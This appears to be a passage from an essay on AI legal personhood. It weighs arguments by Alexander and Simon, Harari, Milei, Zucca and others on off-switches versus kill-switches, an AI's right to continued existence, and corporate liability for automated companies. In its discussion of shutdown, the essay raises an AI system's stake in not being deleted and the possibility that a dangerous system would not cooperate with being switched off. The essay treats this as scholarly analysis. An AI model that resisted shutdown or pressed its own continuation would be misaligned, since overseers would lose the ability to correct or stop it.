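Harari and several prominent figures in AI, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, worry that giving AI rights would make it harder to shut down a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon respond by distinguishing an off-switch, which pauses a system and stores its weights and current state, from a kill-switch, which destroys it. A natural AI person would plausibly have a right to go on existing. Using a kill-switch would violate this right, but a system paused with an off-switch could resume its life later.

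They then apply the ordinary methods of American law for balancing rights. Human beings have a right to life and security, and governments must protect them from AI as from other dangers. The law already restricts people's freedom for the safety of others, sometimes when they have done nothing wrong, as in quarantine, involuntary hospitalization and detention before trial, but it also gives the people it restricts a fair procedure. By analogy, a government could require an off-switch in every AI person and use it on one that seemed dangerous, provided someone regularly reviewed whether the system could safely be turned back on.

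Alexander and Simon add that a system with rights might be more willing to cooperate with being switched off than one that people could delete whenever they liked. This is plausible for an agent that cares about its own future and trusts the courts, but a dangerous system might do neither.

The comparison with quarantine works best when the pause is short. A traveller in quarantine knows roughly when she will get out. If nobody can devise a test that would show a powerful AI system to be safe, reviewers will extend the pause every year, and it will amount to deletion in practice. Alexander and Simon are probably right that rights permit an off-switch. The value of the AI's right to exist then depends on whether anyone is ever likely to turn it back on.

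In *The Rights Monster* (November 2026), Hoel and Aguirre argue that neither natural nor corporate personhood is justified for AI. The two conclusions need different kinds of support. An argument that AI systems have no feelings would count against natural personhood as Alexander and Simon understand it, but not against corporate personhood, since airlines are corporate persons and have no feelings. Ruling out corporate personhood requires showing that AI companies would do more harm than good, as Harari tries to do. Zucca's argument supports only the weaker conclusion that limited liability for AI entities needs strict conditions.

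### Which disputes depend on what a person is

Harari and Milei disagree mainly about the effects of each possible law. Most of Harari's case would disappear if automated companies reliably paid for the harm they did and never gained political power, and most of Milei's would disappear if they regularly ruined people and then vanished. Zucca's argument is also entirely about effects. Neither side has to take a position on whether an AI agent can understand an obligation.

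Leibo and colleagues would still disagree with List and Pettit about whether the slave's owner had made a mistake. They would also still disagree with *Artificial Persons* about whether inconvenience is a reason to withhold personhood from a being with the right abilities.

| Dispute | Theory of personhood or consequences? |
|---|---|
| Whether the slave was a person before anyone said so | theory |
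| Whether convenience can justify excluding a capable AI | theory |
| Whether courts should be able to sue an ownerless AI agent | consequences |
| Whether automated companies should have limited liability | consequences |
| Whether a state may switch off or delete an AI with rights | both |

On the off-switch, Alexander and Simon have to decide which systems are natural persons before they can balance anyone's rights. The balance then depends on how dangerous a system is and whether a pause would make people safe.

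The theory would also become relevant to the suit against an ownerless agent if the agent had more abilities than people had assumed. Suppose that when the court seizes the hotel agent's funds, the agent objects that Lena has already had her refund, produces the receipt, and asks the court to correct its mistake. The court made the agent a defendant only to have something to collect from. But the agent would now be answering a claim and making one of its own, which an arrested ship cannot do, and this would give the judge a reason to listen to it.
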